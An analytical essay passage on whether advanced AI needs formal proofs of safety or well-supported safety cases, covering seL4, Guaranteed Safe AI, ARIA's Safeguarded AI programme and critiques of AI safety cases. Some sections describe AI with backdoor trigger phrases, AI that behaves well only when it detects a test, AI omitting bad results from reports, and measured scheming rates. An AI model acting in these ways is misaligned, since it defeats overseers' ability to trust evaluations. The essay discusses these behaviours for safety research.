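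The most obvious thing that successful targets for proof have in common is their small size. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's creators, treats the cost of verification as growing with the square of the size, so a kernel ten times as large would cost about a hundred times as much to verify. Splitting a program into modules would help in theory, but a minimal kernel has few natural places to split. Engineers can often make the critical part smaller by moving functions out of it, as the designers of Sizewell B's backup did.

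To be worth proving, a part also needs a precise requirement. "The translation behaves as the program allows" and "sound clocks stay within δ of each other" are exact enough to prove. The designers of Flight 903's monitor had no comparable formula for when a data bus was faulty, so they used a rough sign of a fault. In such a case, a proof can show only that the monitor detects the sign.

Proof has the largest advantage over testing when failures depend on unusual inputs. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because five entries were missing from a table. Intel estimated that a random division would go wrong about once in nine billion times, which ordinary tests could easily miss. Intel could not correct the fault with an update because it was in the silicon, and replacing the chips cost $475 million. The company later made formal proof a regular part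 of designing its arithmetic circuits. For software exposed to attackers, even one bad input in nine billion may be too many, because an attacker can look for it.

A part is also more worth proving when much else depends on it. If an ordinary program crashes, a sound kernel can keep the others running, but no program can compensate for a faulty kernel. Likewise, engineers add extra computers so that one failure does no harm, but a design error in the clock synchronisation could disable all of them together.

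These features show where a proof is likely to be worth the effort, which may not be where most of the risk lies. The A340's trouble came from a mistaken idea about how to judge whether a computer was healthy, and proving that the code implemented it correctly would not have helped. The National Academies recommend separating a system's crucial properties from those that are merely desirable, and giving more prominence to assumptions about its environment. Engineers can then decide which crucial properties a proof could establish and test the assumptions it needs. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for the edges of verified code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

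## Does advanced AI need a proof of safety, or can an argument suffice?

The parts of a system that engineers have proved correct are mostly small and have exact requirements. An advanced AI system is neither small nor exactly specified. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and people want it to do things like give good medical advice, for which nobody has a formula. Some researchers still think the most capable systems need a mathematical proof of safety. Others think such a proof is unachievable and that a well-supported argument has to be enough.

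### Why tests may not be enough

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them, which includes asking people to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

A system that does better than any human on average can still have a blind spot. Some programs play the board game Go far better than any human. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat such programs by exploiting their failure to detect when he was about to capture a ring-shaped group of their stones. Dalrymple uses this case in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) to show the limits of benchmarks.

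Somebody could also train a model to misbehave only when it reads a secret phrase. If the phrase is any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁴⁰ possibilities. A tester who had tried a billion phrases a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶.

Tests are weakest against an AI system that can detect them and behaves well only when tested. If a dangerous system detects every test, it is as likely to produce good results as a safe one, so good results are no evidence of safety. But if it mistakes one test in a thousand for real use and misbehaves each time, its chance of passing 10,000 independent tests is about one in 20,000. Testing can therefore still catch a system that sometimes fails to detect tests, as long as the testers recognise the bad behaviour.

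### The case for trusting only proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a way to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, without having to trust it. The AI would write a program and a formal proof that the program meets a specification. A small, trusted checker would verify the proof before the program could run. The AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be very hard. One checker they cite is only 300 lines long.

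They would extend this to physical machines. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones. The design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only with a proof of safety, and the computer chips would run only programs that had one.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because the networks' inner workings are too messy. They would let a network learn how to do a task, then translate what it had learned into ordinary code. They concede that an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can translate all its own knowledge, and by then it could be too late. They therefore also suggest having a second AI study the first one's network.

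They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that this is the only reliable path. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every possible world that fits some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

This is correct for a finite system that the axioms describe completely, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. People may fail to find a proof that exists. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so even the shortest proof that it never reaches a dangerous state might be too long to write down. The axioms may also omit a fact that makes the real system safe. If they describe a room's lock but not its door, nobody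 can use them to prove that the room is secure, even if the door is solid steel.

Tegmark and Omohundro also have a better argument. They accept that a system could be safe without a checked proof, but people would then have to rely on other evidence, which an intelligent opponent could manipulate. An AI that helps to write a test report can leave out bad results, but it can't make a false theorem pass a proof checker by leaving something out of the proof. This is an advantage when the requirement is exact, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. It is much less clear which theorem to prove for the DNA machine.

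### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of methods that they call "guaranteed safe AI". Each method has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which anyone can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. It can cover an AI that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output instead of the AI itself.

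Without a world model, a proof can cover only the relation between the system's inputs and its outputs. For example, engineers could prove that a medical device never gives more than 10 milligrams of a drug, but they would need a model of the patient to prove that the dose never causes harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

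(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a system acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of no violation of at least about 92 per cent over a day, but practically nothing over a year. A guarantee of 99.9999 per cent over a year would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every mistake in the model as a violation, but showing that most mistakes would be harmless requires a further argument.

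People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything a person might do, rather than try to predict what they will do, and that the verifier should show that the system is safe in every case. Suppose a driverless car approaches a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from its path who can run at 3 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. Even if it reacts instantly, a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second can stop in that time only if it is going no faster than 3.5 metres per second, about 13 kilometres an hour. The guarantee is strong, but a car that slowed to this speed for everyone on the pavement would be of little use in a city. The designers could assume that pedestrians rarely run into the road, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

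Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point. They are less convincing when they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. An attacker needs to predict the result of only one successful plan, while the verifier has to cover every action the system might take. The AI's own model could also be accurate but unreadable to people.

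### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, somebody has to write the specification. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input completes the specification for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a similarly complete list of conditions for harm.

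Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

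One way around this is to replace harm with something easier to define. A robot might be required to avoid collisions, and an AI that searches for new drugs might have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. This works best for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications in formal logic that use neural networks to recognise human concepts. The logic would be exact, but it would rely on a trained network to classify injuries, for example, and nobody would have proved that the network classified them correctly.

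In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. A disease might kill 30 per cent of untreated patients, while a competent surgeon loses 2 per cent and an AI surgeon loses 10 per cent. The AI surgeon could meet the specification because it reduces deaths compared with doing nothing, even though it loses five times as many patients as the competent surgeon. Using the competent surgeon as the standard would fix this example, but somebody would then have to define competence. The choice of standard is a value judgement, and Ammann wants the people it affects to have a say in it.

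### Are the sciences exact enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can supply a good enough world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they had them, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting state of the system, which would be very hard to get.

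Omohundro answered that physicists already know the basic laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have well-tested models of larger things such as fluids and elastic materials. He also pointed out that nobody has to verify systems that weren't designed to be verified, because designers can build new ones that are provably safe.

His last point is a good one for locks, chips and software, but nobody can redesign the human body to make it easier to verify. The known laws of physics probably govern every cell, yet no one can use them to calculate whether a new virus would make people ill. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that must be learned by observation. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker compares one such proposal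 to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The thousand years is a figure of speech, but biologists still don't know what much of human DNA does.

Proofs about software differ in a similar way. Proving that a program withstands attack requires describing the program and what attackers can do. Proving that it never damages anything else would require describing everything it might affect, including other people's programs with undiscovered faults. Omohundro has said that he aims for the first kind of proof, which would protect important systems against hostile AI. Many of his critics agree that this would be useful. But it would be only a partial defence, because a hostile AI could also act through anything left unprotected.

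The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised such doubts in 2010, when he asked what "provably safe" could mean for an AGI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his concern that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubted that anyone could prove a real AGI would never stray far from its original goal. He thought such a proof might be possible only for an imaginary AGI that needed an impractical amount of computation.

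His worry about physics now looks minor, since a new theory of quantum gravity, for example, is unlikely to change how computer chips behave. His worry about computation has held up better. *On Controllability of AI* goes further, claiming that nobody could prove a system safe even if it were safe. It also quotes another researcher's intuition that people most likely can't prove anything interesting about extremely complex systems. That intuition is too pessimistic as a general rule. The seL4 kernel's thousands of lines of code have been proved to follow its specification, partly because its developers designed it with a proof in mind.

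### ARIA changes its plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, with David Dalrymple as its first director. Under the original plan, published in early 2024, researchers would show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes to do.

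ARIA had set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for the purpose but cancelled this work in 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA instead spent the money on tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

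Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She says the plan changed partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, announces eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A separate team will attack each verified component to look for weaknesses.

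In August 2026 ARIA moved the whole research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The agency says on the web page for *Mathematics for Safe AI* that the area's founding beliefs still hold, its remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding.

ARIA cited the speed of AI progress and the state of politics as its reasons for giving up its original plan, not a finding that guarantees for AI were impossible. But the change moved the programme away from the hardest problems. A firewall has a fairly precise job, and engineers have already verified software of that general kind. Dalrymple had conceded in 2023 that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible. He suggested using such an AI to write specifications for particular tasks and then produce solutions that people could certify.

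The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. If it succeeds, proofs will become easy to produce, but people will have even more specifications and assumptions to check. Ammann recognises this, and part of the funding goes to tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

### Theorems that depend on something unproved

A theorem can be useful even if it doesn't settle whether a system is safe. Suppose somebody proves that if a statement X is true, then an AI is safe. The theorem helps if people have better reasons to believe X than they had to believe the AI was safe. If they were 90 per cent sure the AI was safe and are 99.9 per cent sure of X, they can now be at least 99.9 per cent sure the AI is safe.

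Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an extreme example of a convincing claim without a proof. Some people who favour theorems but don't insist on complete proofs say they would run an AI that was safe if and only if the conjecture was true. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. By the usual heuristic count, an even number of that size should be the sum of two primes in roughly 10¹⁵ ways, and larger numbers in even more. An exception would require almost perfect cancellation for a reason that nobody has noticed. Such a reason did make the similar count for a³ + b³ = c³ wrong, but that count had predicted only a few scattered solutions.

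In practice, X would be something like "the training examples resemble the situations the AI will meet", which is much less certain than Goldbach's conjecture. People may not even agree on what it means, and finding a useful theorem to prove is probably harder than proving it.

A theorem's premise may also be slightly false, and whether this matters depends on the theorem. Mathematicians often treat the training of a neural network as a smooth, continuous process, although a computer changes the network's numbers in small jumps. Suppose training adjusts a single number x to make 5x² as small as possible. In the continuous version, x always moves towards 0. In the computer's version, each step subtracts a fixed multiple η of the slope, which is 10x, so x becomes (1 − 10η)x. With η = 0.01, x shrinks by a tenth at each step, which is close to the continuous behaviour. With η = 0.3, x goes from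 1 to −2, then 4, then −8, and passes a million after twenty steps. The theorem about the continuous process is correct, but to use it safely engineers also need to know how small the steps must be. Duhem likewise wanted proof that a nearly true premise has a nearly true consequence.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have tried to adapt safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published outlines of such cases.

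A safety case can use support that a proof can't, such as test results, training records, limits on who may use the model and plans for monitoring it. It can also include a formal proof where one exists. It doesn't need a mathematical definition of harm, because people can judge whether an example is harmful. Some informal arguments are strong. For example, a model that can't do even the easy parts of an attack on a computer network, despite expert help, is unlikely to carry out the whole attack alone.

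Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that developers need a safety case that quantifies the risk, and that experiments, theory or both can support it. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas fewer than 0.4 per cent of modern bridges fail per decade, and they attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. But engineers achieved it without formally proving that their bridges were safe, so the example also supports the view that a good argument can be enough.

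Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think safety cases for AI use the name more than the method. They say AI researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because nobody has found anything seriously wrong with it. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for instance with simulated bird strikes, but they base their argument for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its design. An AI developer could likewise record what it removed from the training data, why it chose its training method, and which dangers remained after each step.

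They also criticise how researchers build some of these arguments. One outline uses test results to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why the results support it. If a model has failed fifty hacking tasks, the developers still need to explain why real attacks aren't easier than the tasks and why better tools wouldn't help the model. They also need to explain why they think it was trying, a question that hardly arises when engineers test a bridge.

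The choice of hazards is another problem. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, which it describes as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask at what point a badly chosen goal becomes a hazard under such a definition. They note that if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, even a negligible chance of it gives an infinite risk. The calculation is then useless, because cutting the chance from one in a thousand to one in a trillion leaves the risk infinite. They suggest the British rule that whoever is responsible must reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. In AI, however, the developer would pay for the reductions while everybody else bore most of the risk, so it matters who judges when that point has been reached.

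Some risk always remains, and Feakins and colleagues want developers to state it. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. The work reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 cases in a million tasks. The true rate could also be higher if the model sometimes recognised that it was in a test.

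Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm the judgement of the people who write and read them. He would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence gathered throughout development, and that his criticism applies to those that companies write afterwards to justify a decision. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that AI companies would use it properly when hurrying to release a product. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also had good guidance, and they still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

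### Where the positions really part

The two sides mostly agree about systems with exact requirements. For example, few people would object to a proof that a firewall blocks the connections it should. There is also little disagreement about general chatbots, since few people believe that anyone could now prove one harmless. Between these extremes, the two sides disagree largely about how much of the danger people can specify. Somebody who mainly fears that AI will break into computers has more reason to hope for proofs than somebody who fears new diseases or mass persuasion.

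They also differ on whether a system might work against the people checking it. If it won't, tests and records are ordinary evidence, and a safety case can be as good as one for an aircraft. If it might, the safety case needs evidence that the system couldn't have influenced. An argument that a model is too weak to fool its testers can meet this need for a while, but it fails as models improve. A formal proof doesn't have this weakness, but a hostile AI could exploit a mistake in the specification, especially if the AI had helped write it.

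The third disagreement is about whether people could correct a failure. Suppose developers release a hundred models in turn, and each safety argument has an independent 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong. Developers should then expect about one failure, which they can learn from if they notice it and can repair the damage. But if the first failure puts an AI permanently beyond human control, the chance of getting through all hundred releases safely is only about 37 per cent. Raising that to 99 per cent would require cutting each argument's chance of being badly wrong to about 0.01 per cent. People who expect to learn from small failures can therefore accept arguments that would be reckless if the first failure were permanent.

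But a proof may not be available even if we need one. In that case, Tegmark and Omohundro would never run a powerful system that lacks a proof. This protects people only if everyone else who could run such a system also refrains, so they want the hardware to enforce the rule. That would require broad international agreement, and according to Ammann, even timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.
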